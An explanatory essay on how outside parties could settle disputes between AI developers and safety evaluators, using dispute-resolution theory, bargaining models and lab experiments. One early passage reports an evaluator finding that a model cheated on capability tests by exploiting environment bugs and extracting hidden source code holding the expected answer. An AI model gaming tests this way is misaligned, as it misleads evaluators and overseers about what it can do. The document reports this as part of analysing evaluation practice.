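# Third-party resolution of disputes over AI safety and evaluations

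## What the disputes are about and who can settle them

Third-party dispute resolution means bringing in an outsider to settle a disagreement or help settle it. Courts, arbitrators and mediators routinely play this role in business, labour relations and diplomacy. In AI safety, the practice is new and mostly informal.

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, mainly for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Many also let outside evaluators (organisations separate from the developer) test the models or review the company's safety claims. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. When a developer and an outsider disagree, a third party can give an opinion that both are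 free to reject (advisory resolution) or make a decision that they have to follow, either because they agreed to or because the law requires it (binding resolution).

### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about an evaluation result, the number or finding a test produces. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (METR, 2026). METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

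METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

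Another thousand runs on the same tasks would narrow the uncertainty around each figure, but they would not settle which scoring rule to use, and that choice accounts for most of the distance between 11.3 and 270. One reader could argue that a model which finds the hidden answer has shown real skill, and another could reply that it hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Extra data would do more for the 71-hour figure, since discarding the cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, but somebody would still have to decide whether discarding was right. All three figures came from METR, but two organisations could have disagreed over the same choice.

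A dispute can also concern the safety conclusion, the step from test results to a claim about risk. People can agree on the claim but disagree about whether the results support it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed that the risk was very low but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample in a survey of model use and to a summary that had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own evaluations.

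Other disputes are about what an outside evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may tell the public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, NPR reports. It got four and cut the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR did its Sol evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

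Deployment disputes are about whether to release a model, and under what safeguards. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), OpenAI treated Sol and its two smaller siblings as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, found that none of them reached "High" in AI self-improvement, and judged its own safeguards sufficient. OpenAI both wrote and applied the thresholds. METR's post supported a weaker claim, that Sol fell short of "Critical", the level above "High", in self-improvement. An evaluator who believed that Sol did reach "High" in self-improvement, or that the safeguards were inadequate, would have had a deployment dispute with OpenAI. No outside evaluator seems to have raised one publicly over this release.

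### Control over the decision and control over the evidence

The standard vocabulary for comparing ways of settling disputes comes from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who ran experiments on legal procedure in the 1970s. They distinguish decision control, the power to determine the outcome of a dispute, from process control, the power to determine what evidence and arguments the decision-maker considers. Process control includes control over the investigation that produces the evidence. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) sets out their theory in detail.

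Decision control and control over the evidence can belong to different people. In an American or English trial, the court holds decision control, while the opposing sides do most of the investigating and choose what to present. In the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge holds both kinds of control. Two parties who bargain without a third party keep both.

AI evaluation is unusual by these standards because the developer usually controls both the decision and much of the evidence. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. METR chose its own tasks and scoring rules, so it had some process control. But when its time-horizon figures proved unreliable, it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If a contract made an evaluator's verdict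 binding but let the developer decide what the evaluator sees, the quality of the ruling would be limited by that access.

Thibaut and Walker also separated disputes by what the parties want from them. In a "cognitive conflict", everyone is better off with the correct answer, as in scientific inquiry, their model case. In a "conflict of interest", one side's gain is the other's loss. They recommended inquisitorial procedures for cognitive conflicts and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. For the rare dispute that mixes the two, they recommended a procedure with separate stages for settling the facts and deciding who gets what.

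A dispute over an evaluation result looks cognitive, since OpenAI and METR both have reason to want to know what Sol can do, but it becomes mixed once a release depends on the result. Disputes over publication and deployment are closer to conflicts of interest from the outset, though the public also has a stake in them. On Thibaut and Walker's logic, a technical body might rule on a model's capabilities while someone else decides what to do about them.

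The United States nearly tried something similar. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for scientific judgment, which became known as the "science court", where qualified experts would settle disputed facts before politicians argued over policy. President Ford supported the idea and a federal task force reported favourably on it, Sevier recounts, but it met fierce criticism at a public hearing in 1976. Critics doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from moral and political questions, and thought that a final ruling went against the way science works. The Carter administration was much less keen, and the planned test case never took place.

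The first of those criticisms has some force in the case of the Sol figures, because how to score cheating depends partly on what the test is for, and expertise alone may not settle that. The objection to finality seems easier to answer, since a ruling could decide which figure a company must use for one release while researchers continue to debate the measure.

### From negotiation to the courtroom

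The main procedures run from those that leave the decision with the parties to those that take it away.

| Procedure | What the third party does | What the parties keep |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | There is no third party | The whole decision |
| Mediation | Helps the parties reach their own agreement | The whole decision |
| Advisory opinion | Gives a view on who is right or what should happen | The right to reject that view |
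| Expert determination | Settles one technical question, usually with binding effect under a contract | Every other question in the dispute |
| Arbitration | Hears both sides in private and issues a binding ruling | The choice of arbitrator, and of whether to arbitrate at all |
| Court or regulator | Decides under powers that come from law | The right to argue their case and, often, to appeal |

Real procedures don't always fit neatly into these categories. *Procedure*, a 1976 study by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, describes twelve models of dispute resolution, ranging from total control by the decision-maker to total control by the disputants. Its "mediator" listens to both sides and suggests a resolution that either may refuse, which is close to giving an advisory opinion. In its "moot", the third party and both disputants must all agree on the outcome. A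 rule that an AI model could be released only with the consent of both its developer and an evaluator would work much like a moot, since the evaluator could block a release but not order one.

Expert determination, which is missing from their list, seems the natural fit for a dispute over a result. A specialist could rule on whether a model's score crosses a threshold. The contract would have to set the scoring rule or say explicitly that the specialist may choose it. Otherwise the losing side could challenge the rule even if it accepted the specialist's arithmetic.

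Arbitration would suit a broader dispute, such as whether a developer gave an evaluator the access it promised. E-International Relations' *Review* of a book on territorial arbitration describes arbitration as a hybrid in which the parties can shape the procedure to their needs, as in mediation, but are bound by the outcome, as in court. Unlike arbitrators, courts and regulators can act without the parties' consent, though their powers over AI developers vary by jurisdiction.

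Parties can also use more than one procedure, one after another. For workplace disputes, IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* recommends a non-binding stage such as mediation before any binding stage such as arbitration, because the earlier stage can lower unrealistic expectations and encourage a voluntary settlement. It also warns that parties may come to rely on these procedures more and more.

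### Prior cooperation, salience and power

Political scientists have studied why parties do not use binding procedures more often, most closely in disputes between governments. In *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, Gent and Shannon (2011) identify three influences on a state's willingness to let a third party decide: how salient the issue is, what options the state has outside the procedure, and the history of negotiations. Gent and Shannon (2014) add the balance of power, arguing that states pursue and comply with binding rulings only when they expect the rulings to reflect it. For AI disputes, the corresponding factors are prior cooperation, salience and power asymmetry. Companies and nonprofits are not states, so it is unclear how well these findings apply to them.

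Salience is how much the outcome of a dispute matters to a party, and it can differ sharply between two parties to the same dispute. A large developer usually cares much more about the release date of a flagship model than about the wording of one paragraph in an outside report. A small nonprofit evaluator may see that paragraph as the whole point of its work, because its reputation depends on publishing what it found. A developer should therefore find it easier to accept a binding ruling on publication than one on release, unless the paragraph would delay the release.

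Power asymmetry is a difference in how well each party can get its way without an agreement. If talks break down, the developer can usually release its model anyway or look for another evaluator, while a nonprofit evaluator loses its access to the unreleased model and has to wait for the public version. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Funding only partly strengthens an evaluator's position. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, yet METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator still has some leverage because it can decline the work, and METR was free to publish any part of its Sol evaluation that rested only on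 public information.

Prior cooperation is the parties' record of working together and keeping agreements, with each other or with the third party. METR has built such a record with Anthropic by repeatedly reviewing the company's risk reports since October 2025. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same kind of non-disclosure agreement and the same approval requirement that later applied to its evaluation of Sol. By the time of the Sol evaluation, METR was relying on what it called an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not interfere with the conclusions. A nonprofit on its first job for a developer would have little reason to trust such an understanding, and might want a written right to publish and somebody to enforce it. Prior cooperation could therefore make a party more willing to accept a binding ruling, or make the ruling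 seem unnecessary.

### Who decides now

Developers generally make the release decision themselves, and outside evaluators advise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that third-party assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but do not replace them, and that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they consider most useful. An evaluator's findings may lead to fixes, further tests or a delay, but the developer decides which. There are exceptions, some only partial. Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed that an expert panel will verify any declaration of artificial general intelligence. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, and several laws and bills would give a regulator or a licensed verifier a say.

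## Theory: when giving up the decision pays

A developer that decides for itself when to release its AI models needs a reason to hand that decision to someone else. The most likely reason is credibility. A company that promises in advance to obey a verdict shows some confidence in its own safety work, so customers and regulators may trust a favourable verdict more. Whether the extra trust is worth the risk that the verdict blocks a release depends on a few quantities, which a small worked example with invented numbers can illustrate.

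### A developer's choice in numbers

Suppose releasing an AI model is worth V to its developer, and keeping it in the lab is worth nothing. A neutral third party will study the evidence and favour release with probability p. If the procedure is advisory, the developer can override an adverse opinion but loses k through bad press, lost customers and trouble with regulators. A favourable opinion makes the release more credible, which adds c to its value under advisory resolution and a larger amount, C, under binding resolution.

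Under advisory resolution the developer can expect

p(V + c) + (1 − p) × (the larger of V − k and 0).

The second part covers an adverse opinion. The developer then releases anyway if V is greater than k, and otherwise gives up. Under binding resolution an adverse ruling leaves it with nothing, so it can expect

p(V + C).

Subtracting one from the other, binding resolution is better for the developer when

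p(C − c) > (1 − p) × (the larger of V − k and 0).

The left side of the inequality is the extra credibility multiplied by the chance of getting it, and the right side is the value of being able to override the decision multiplied by the chance of wanting to. With p = 0.7, c = 1 and C = 3, binding resolution is better whenever V − k is below about 4.7.

| Value of release (V) | Cost of overriding (k) | Advisory payoff | Binding payoff |
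|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

In the top row, the advisory payoff is 0.7 × 11 plus 0.3 × 6. Raising k from 4 to 8 makes the right to override less valuable, so the developer switches to binding resolution. Raising V to 20 makes that right valuable again, so the developer switches back to advisory resolution.

V stands for salience, and k for one side of power asymmetry. A developer with a dominant product and no regulator to answer to has a low k and little reason to accept a binding procedure. High salience alone doesn't rule out such a procedure, because only the gap between V and k matters. If V is 20 and k is 16, binding resolution wins narrowly, by 16.1 to 15.9. Both could be high in practice, since the releases that matter most to a company are often those that journalists and legislators watch most closely.

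Prior cooperation enters the model through several of the existing variables, so it can favor either binding or advisory resolution. A developer that has worked with a neutral before and found it fair may put p at 0.9 instead of 0.7. Binding resolution is then better, by 20.7 to 20.1, even with V at 20 and k at 8. But a developer with a long record of following advice may find that outsiders already trust its advisory reviews. If that raises c from 1 to 2.5, then with V at 10 and k at 8 advisory resolution is better, by 9.35 to 9.1, because a formal promise to obey adds too little trust to justify giving up the decision. Cooperation can also raise k, since overriding a long-standing partner may end the partnership.

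The example makes two simplifications that favour binding resolution. It treats p as the same under both procedures, although a neutral whose decision is final might be more cautious about approving a release. With V at 10 and k at 8, binding resolution stops being worthwhile if p falls from 0.7 to below about 0.64. The example also treats C − c as fixed. If the developer would lose more by overriding adverse advice than it would gain from the release, it would follow the advice anyway, and outsiders who understand this should trust the advisory procedure about as much as the binding one. A promise to obey adds the most credibility when people suspect that the developer would otherwise override.

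### When the outside party would refuse

An outside evaluator or a campaign group that opposes a release has a different calculation to make. Say that stopping a release the neutral opposes is worth S to it. Say also that a binding agreement would make it drop its objections after a favourable ruling, and that the right to keep pressing them is worth R. If V is greater than k, the developer would ignore adverse advice, so a binding ruling gives the outsider S with probability 1 − p and costs it R with probability p. It should agree when

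(1 − p)S > pR.

If p is 0.7, S must be more than 2.3 times R. An outsider for whom S is 10 would accept if R were 4 and refuse if R were 5. It would also refuse if it thought the neutral was too friendly to the developer, because with a high p it would be giving up the right to object for a small chance of stopping anything.

When k is greater than V, the outsider should refuse, regardless of the other numbers. The developer would follow adverse advice anyway, so the outsider would give up R and gain nothing.

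Together, the two calculations leave fairly narrow room for a voluntary agreement. The developer refuses when V − k is above 4.7, and the outsider refuses when it is below zero. Both gain only between those values, where the developer would override an adverse opinion but wouldn't profit much from doing so. The contract can widen that range by requiring less of the outsider. If it binds the developer on release but leaves an evaluator free to publish its disagreement, R is close to zero and the evaluator has little to lose.

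The two sides may also disagree about p. A developer that puts it at 0.9 and an outsider that puts it at 0.5 could both sign, each expecting to come out ahead.

### Hearing an expert or letting the expert decide

The analysis so far assumes that all parties have the same information. In practice, a developer usually knows more about its AI model than a regulator does, and an evaluator may know more about a particular danger than the developer. Economists have studied whether someone who knows less should take advice from a better-informed party with different aims and then decide, or let that party decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing over the decision is better as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the less-informed party's uncertainty.

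The standard illustration is the "uniform-quadratic" case, which *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applied to investors and financial advisers who earn commissions. In an AI version, a regulator chooses how openly a developer may release a model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no restrictions). The best choice for the public is x, which the developer knows. The regulator knows only that x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 ("uniform"). The regulator wants to choose x, but the developer wants x + b, where b is its bias towards openness. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what it wanted ("quadratic"), so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

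Suppose b is 0.1 and the regulator merely listens. If it believed every number it heard, the developer would overstate x by 0.1, so the regulator can't trust precise claims. But the developer can credibly report whether x is below or above 0.3, and the regulator responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose x is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. It prefers the low response when x is below 0.3 and the high one when x is above 0.3. The regulator's average loss is 0.031.

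If the regulator lets the developer decide, the result is always 0.1 too open and the loss is 0.01, about a third as much. The regulator gives up some control, but the decision uses everything the developer knows.

This advantage holds in the uniform-quadratic case whenever talk conveys any information, which it does for b below 1/4. For b between 1/4 and about 0.29 (exactly, 1/(2√3)), the regulator learns nothing from what the developer says, but still does better by letting the developer decide than by picking 0.5 itself. Above that range, the regulator does better deciding alone.

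The argument can support opposite policies, depending on who the expert is. If the developer is the biased expert and the public knows less, the argument supports letting companies regulate themselves when their aims are close to the public's. Much of the disagreement between critics and companies is about whether those aims are close. If a specialist evaluator knows more than the developer, for example about biological risks, the argument supports making the evaluator's verdict binding, even if the developer finds the evaluator somewhat too cautious.

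Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the uninformed side worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A likely reason is that an expert who fears a veto slants its proposals, which makes its advice unreliable again. If a developer hands a decision to an evaluator but keeps an emergency override, the override could do more harm than it seems to. Dessein found that in some cases the best choice is to give control to an intermediary instead of the expert.

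*Informational control and organizational design* reaches the reverse of Dessein's main result under a different assumption. If the uninformed side can limit how precise the expert's information is, without seeing that information, it can do better by listening to the expert than by handing over the decision. A developer that restricts an evaluator's access might therefore get more useful advice by its own standards. But when the developer is the one listening, this calculation leaves out the public's interests.

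Advice also has more than one audience. In Ottaviani's analysis, some investors take recommendations literally and others correct for the adviser's bias, and the adviser can't tell them apart. The adviser then exaggerates by more than its bias. With a bias b of 0.1 and half the investors credulous, it adds 0.2 to every recommendation. Careful investors subtract it and learn the exact truth, while credulous ones follow the inflated number. A developer's published risk report probably has readers of both kinds.

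### Adding a neutral

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, put a neutral between the two sides in the same setting. They compared three procedures, each designed as well as possible for the side that has to decide:

- In negotiation, the two sides exchange messages for any finite number of rounds, and then the uninformed side decides.
- In mediation, the informed side reports privately to a neutral, who recommends a decision that the uninformed side may reject. Despite the name, this is advisory resolution.
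- In arbitration, the neutral's announcement is binding.

The best arbitration is never worse than the best mediation, because an arbitrator could copy a mediator's rule. The best mediation is never worse than the best negotiation, because a mediator could reproduce what the parties would have reached by talking. Goltsman and colleagues worked out when each is strictly better. Arbitration does better than mediation whenever b is below 1/2. Mediation does better than any finite negotiation when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. When b is at most 1/8, two rounds of negotiation do as well as mediation. When b is 1/2 or more, the parties' aims are too far apart for any procedure to help.

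The formulas in the two papers give the following average losses for the side that decides. Lower is better.

| Procedure | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without asking anyone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Hear one message from the informed side | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Best non-binding recommendation | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.070 |
| Let the informed side decide freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
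| Best binding ruling | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

Under the best binding rule, the arbitrator gives the informed side whatever it asks for, up to a ceiling of 1 − b. With b at 0.2, the developer could choose any degree of openness up to 0.8. Most of the time the release would be 0.2 more open than the regulator would like, and the arbitrator would knowingly allow that because otherwise the developer would stop telling the truth. A mediator can't offer the same deal, because a regulator free to reject the recommendation would subtract the 0.2, and the developer would foresee this and stop reporting honestly. The developer also benefits from binding resolution. In this example, its average loss is 0.021 under the best arbitration and 0.093 under the best mediation.

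The best mediator adds random error on purpose. With b = 0.2 again, a developer that sends the regulator a single message directly can credibly report only whether x is above or below 0.1, and the regulator answers with 0.55 or 0.05. Under the best rule that Goltsman and colleagues describe, the mediator recommends 0.2 whenever the developer reports an x below 0.2. For higher reports, it recommends 0.6 fifteen times out of sixteen and 0.2 otherwise. A regulator that receives the low recommendation can't be sure that x is low, so its best guess is 0.2 rather than 0.1. The developer therefore loses less by reporting a low x. If x is 0.15, the developer would claim a high value when talking directly to the regulator but prefers to report the low one through the mediator.

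Without the random error this mediator would be useless, because the developer could blur its own message just as well. An AI evaluator whose policy was to give the wrong verdict one time in sixteen would probably lose its reputation, so the gains in the table's middle row may be out of reach in practice. An evaluator can still be useful because it runs its own tests, whereas the neutral in this theory knows only what the informed side reports.

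In Goltsman and colleagues' setting, the side that knows less hands over the decision, whereas the developer in the worked example at the start of this section both knew about its AI model and decided on release. Their result therefore applies more directly to a regulator, a large customer or a company board that relies on its engineers than to a developer with full knowledge and full control.

A third party doesn't always need binding power to help. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, studied states that might go to war, where an arbitrator usually can't enforce a decision. They found that a mediator could do as well as an arbitrator with enforcement power by collecting confidential information from both sides and making recommendations that don't reveal to a strong state that its opponent is weak. The closest AI equivalent would be a neutral third party that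 hears in confidence how much delay a developer could bear and how strong an evaluator's evidence is. That seems most useful in disputes over access or publication, where each side has reason to hide how far it would go.

### How an expected ruling changes bargaining

Many disputes never reach the neutral because the parties settle first, and the ruling they expect affects the terms. Farber and Katz (1979), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, analysed this in American public-sector union disputes where binding arbitration over pay and conditions had replaced the strike. Their central concept is the contract zone, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to arbitration. A strike creates such a zone because it costs both sides money. Arbitration is cheap by comparison, so the zone has to come mainly from uncertainty about the arbitrator's ruling. People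 who dislike risk will settle for a little less than they expect the arbitrator to award them.

Imagine an evaluator that wants 20 days of access to an unreleased AI model and a developer that offers 5, which leaves 15 days in dispute. Write A for the share of those days that the evaluator expects an arbitrator to award it, and B for the share that the developer expects the evaluator to get. The width of the contract zone, as a share of the disputed days, is then

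(B − A) + ½ × (r₁s₁² + r₂s₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ measure how much each side dislikes risk, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the award as each side sees it. (Farber and Katz use the opposite sign for attitudes to risk.)

If both sides expect an even split, with r = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the zone is 8% of the disputed days, or 1.2 days. The evaluator would accept as few as 11.9 days, and the developer would grant up to 13.1. Mild optimism on both sides removes the zone. If the evaluator expects 55% and the developer expects to concede only 45%, the width is negative and they go to the arbitrator. Mutual pessimism of the same size would widen the zone to 2.7 days.

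Experience can also shrink the zone. Farber and Katz argue that as parties see more rulings, their expectations converge and their uncertainty falls. Halving the standard deviation in the example cuts the zone from 1.2 days to 0.3. With no uncertainty left, the parties can only agree on what the arbitrator would have ordered anyway, so they can't use knowledge that only they have. For example, they might know that one extra week on a single dangerous capability would be worth more than several extra days spread over everything.

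The zone also disappears if one side likes risk more than the other dislikes it. In the working-paper version of *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, Farber and Katz (1977) suggest that a public employer might come to like risk because it can blame a bad award on the arbitrator and take the credit for a good one. An AI company's executives might also find it easier to tell investors about a delay that an arbitrator ordered than one they conceded. Without a zone, both sides would rely entirely on the arbitrator, which Farber and Katz call a total "chilling" of bargaining.

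"Chilling" more often refers to a milder problem, in which parties hold back concessions because they expect the arbitrator to split the difference. With offers of 5 and 20 days, splitting gives 12.5. If the evaluator lowers its demand from 20 days to 16, it gets 10.5 and loses two days, so it has a motive to stay at 20 or ask for 30. Practitioners are less worried than theorists. The National Academy of Arbitrators' *Interest arbitration*, a review of disputes involving police, firefighters, transit workers, airlines and baseball, concludes that the fear of chilling is unfounded, though arbitrators have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Laboratory experiments offer a more independent test.

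Final-offer arbitration is the best-known proposed cure. The arbitrator must choose one side's last offer and can't compromise. Suppose the evaluator asks for 20 days, the other side offers 5, and the arbitrator privately thinks 12 is right. The arbitrator picks 5 because it is slightly closer. If the evaluator had asked for 16, it would have won. A party that makes an extreme offer therefore risks losing everything, and the added risk is supposed to push the parties towards a settlement.

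Farber and Katz doubted that this would always work, because more uncertainty widens the contract zone only if the two sides are, on balance, risk-averse. It can also change who benefits from a settlement. In their 1977 analysis, a side that is twice as risk-averse as its opponent has to get two-thirds of the contract zone to avoid being worse off when the procedure becomes riskier. If bargaining power is equal, the more risk-averse side does worse. A small nonprofit evaluator whose next project depends on access is probably more risk-averse than a large developer, so final-offer arbitration could make their settlements more frequent but also more favourable to the developer.

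Final-offer arbitration has a more basic flaw for factual questions, because the arbitrator may have to endorse an answer they believe is wrong. If one side defended the lowest of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the other defended the highest, an arbitrator who preferred the middle figure would still have to choose one of those two. The method is much better suited to setting days of access, fees and deadlines than to deciding what an AI model can do.

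### When the parties doubt the neutral's competence

All of these results depend on assumptions about the neutral or the expert that AI disputes may not satisfy. In the worked example, release is worth V to the developer both before and after an adverse opinion, which makes sense only if the developer thinks the neutral's judgement is worthless. Suppose instead that the developer respects the neutral, and that an adverse opinion would convince it that release was worth 6 rather than 20. With k at 8, it would no longer want to override the opinion. The advisory payoff would drop from 18.3 to 14.7, below the binding payoff of 16.1. So a developer with a lot at stake could rationally accept a binding ruling from a neutral it trusts and refuse one from a neutral it thinks incompetent. If outsiders doubt the neutral, however, C is no higher than c, and the developer gains nothing by binding itself.

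Dessein's result and the uniform-quadratic case assume that the expert is better informed. The argument for handing over the decision weakens quickly without that advantage. If the expert's bias b is 0.2, for example, the expert must remove 48% of the uncertainty, measured by variance, before letting it decide is better than deciding with no information. If b is 0.1, it must remove only 12%. A developer and an evaluator who disagree about how much the evaluator's tests reveal could each apply the theory correctly and reach opposite conclusions about who should decide.

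Goltsman and colleagues assume a neutral arbitrator whom both sides trust and who knows b. An arbitrator that underestimated a developer's bias would set the ceiling too high, and one that overestimated it would block releases needlessly. Their arbitrator needs no technical skill, since the informed side supplies all the facts. But an AI arbitrator that had to judge for itself whether a set of tests supports a claim about risk would need considerable technical skill.

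Doubts about an arbitrator's competence can make a settlement more or less likely. If both sides think the arbitrator is unpredictable, arbitration is riskier, and cautious parties have more reason to settle. But if each side is sure that a competent arbitrator would agree with it, the contract zone closes, and the loser is likely to conclude that the arbitrator was incompetent.

The theory assumes that one party knows the relevant fact, but in some disputes there is no such fact. In the uniform-quadratic case, the developer knows x, and the only difficulty is getting the developer to reveal it. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI or METR was hiding the correct way to score Sol's cheating. When the parties disagree about the standard itself, they can't judge a neutral's competence by its past accuracy, because they don't agree on what counts as accurate.

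## Experiments on who wants to keep the decision

The examples in the previous section assume that developers and evaluators choose the procedure with the highest payoff. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested how people actually choose, mostly with students and small sums of money. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a dispute over an AI evaluation, so the evidence comes from other kinds of disagreement.

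### Preferences among procedures

In the first wave of this research, Thibaut, Walker and their students asked people which procedure they would want if they were in a dispute. In *Some Determinants of Preference for Modes of Conflict Resolution*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues (1976) compared five procedures, ranging from most to least outside intervention. In an autocratic procedure, the third party decides and also controls how the facts are presented. In arbitration, it decides after the disputants have presented their cases. The other three were the moot (in which the disputants and the third party must all agree), mediation, and bargaining with no third party.

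Arbitration was the most popular, followed by the moot, mediation, the autocratic procedure and bargaining. Arbitration and the autocratic procedure are both binding, but they ranked first and fourth. The obvious difference between them is process control, or control over the evidence. Participants seem to have been fairly willing to give up the decision as long as they could present their own case.

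LaTour and colleagues also varied three features of the situation. Participants were more willing to accept heavy third-party intervention if they faced time pressure, if they had a shared standard for judging the dispute, or if one side's gain was the other's loss rather than both sides gaining or losing together.

These effects depended on one another, however. Opposed outcomes mattered only without time pressure, while a standard mattered only under time pressure and when the two sides' outcomes went together. If the same pattern held in AI, a written scoring rule would make a developer more inclined to want a binding ruling when both sides wanted the correct score before a deadline. It would have little effect in a dispute over whether to release a model next week, because the two sides want different outcomes.

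The experimenters also had participants describe their ideal procedure using eight features, such as the chance to present evidence and the certainty of getting a decision. The experimenters chose these features, so participants couldn't show whether they cared about anything else.

Houlden, LaTour and their co-authors followed this up in 1978 by studying how process control and decision control separately influence preference. Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) count their study among those that tie approval of a procedure to self-interest, meaning how favourable people think their outcome is and how much control they think they have over it. The rival account is that people infer their standing from how others treat them during a dispute. Tyler and colleagues think each account has some support. On the second account, an evaluator might resent a developer that ignored its questions even if the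 ruling favoured the evaluator.

Later experiments mostly support the importance of process control. In one, 119 undergraduates judged a procedure fairer when it gave them more say over the content of the hearing, whether or not the decision was binding. In another, participants bargained until they got stuck and then went to mediation or arbitration. Control over the decision made very little difference to how they rated the procedure or the outcome.

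The early finding that people favor arbitration has held up less well. A more recent set of three experiments re-examined the early conclusions and found that mediation ranked first, especially when the mediator helps the parties talk without assessing who is right. The 1976 ranking is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would welcome arbitration. The finding about process control is more useful because it suggests that a developer might accept a binding ruling more readily if it could present its own evidence and question the evaluator's.

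### The price of keeping control

People can say they want control without giving anything up for it, and they might want it only because they expect to decide better than someone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separates that motive from the desire for control for its own sake, and puts a price on the latter.

Participants played in pairs, as a principal and an agent. Whoever held the decision chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The principal started with the decision and named the minimum effort the agent would have to put in for the principal to hand it over. At that minimum, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over.

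Keeping the decision and handing it over each amount to a gamble with known payoffs and a known chance of success. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered the same people the same gambles as plain lotteries, with nobody in control, and asked how much money each was worth to them. Someone who cared only about the money should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the lottery from handing over the decision about 17% more than the one from keeping it, which means they had required roughly that much extra to give up the decision.

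A premium of that size could change the answer in the previous section's worked example. With a release worth 10 and a cost of 8 for overriding advice, binding resolution beat advisory resolution by 9.1 to 8.3, a gain of about 10%. An executive who valued control as much as the average participant did would have turned that gain down. The comparison is loose, because a developer under a binding procedure gives up only the right to override.

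People might value control because they like power, dislike depending on others, or want to rely on themselves. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested these three motives in France and Japan. Participants in both countries put a significant value on control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only significant motive.

Companies usually make big decisions in groups, and a further experiment compared teams with individuals. Teams that reached decisions smoothly valued control much less than individuals did, often at close to nothing, while teams that argued before deciding valued control very highly. An AI company whose safety and product staff disagree about a release might therefore be more reluctant to hand over the decision than a united company, even though divided companies probably have the most use for an outside ruling.

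### Does arbitration cause disputes?

A binding procedure can also change how people bargain before anyone uses it. The previous section described the predictions that conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any award, discourages bargaining and that final-offer arbitration removes this effect.

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues tested the second prediction in the laboratory in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990), later published in *Econometrica*. Pairs of participants bargained over money. If they failed to agree, a computer acting as the arbitrator drew a value for the fair award from a fixed distribution. The distribution was the same for both kinds of arbitration, so it could not explain any difference in their dispute rates.

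In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), pairs were far more likely to settle when there was no arbitration and failing to agree cost them the whole sum. When arbitration was available, the final-offer version produced at least as many disputes as the conventional one, contrary to the prediction. The dispute rate was 10 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under the conventional treatment with the same spread of awards.

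Ashenfelter and colleagues found fewer disputes under conventional arbitration when the arbitrator's awards were more variable, as the contract-zone model predicts for people who dislike risk. They called this tentative evidence that their negotiators were risk-averse on average.

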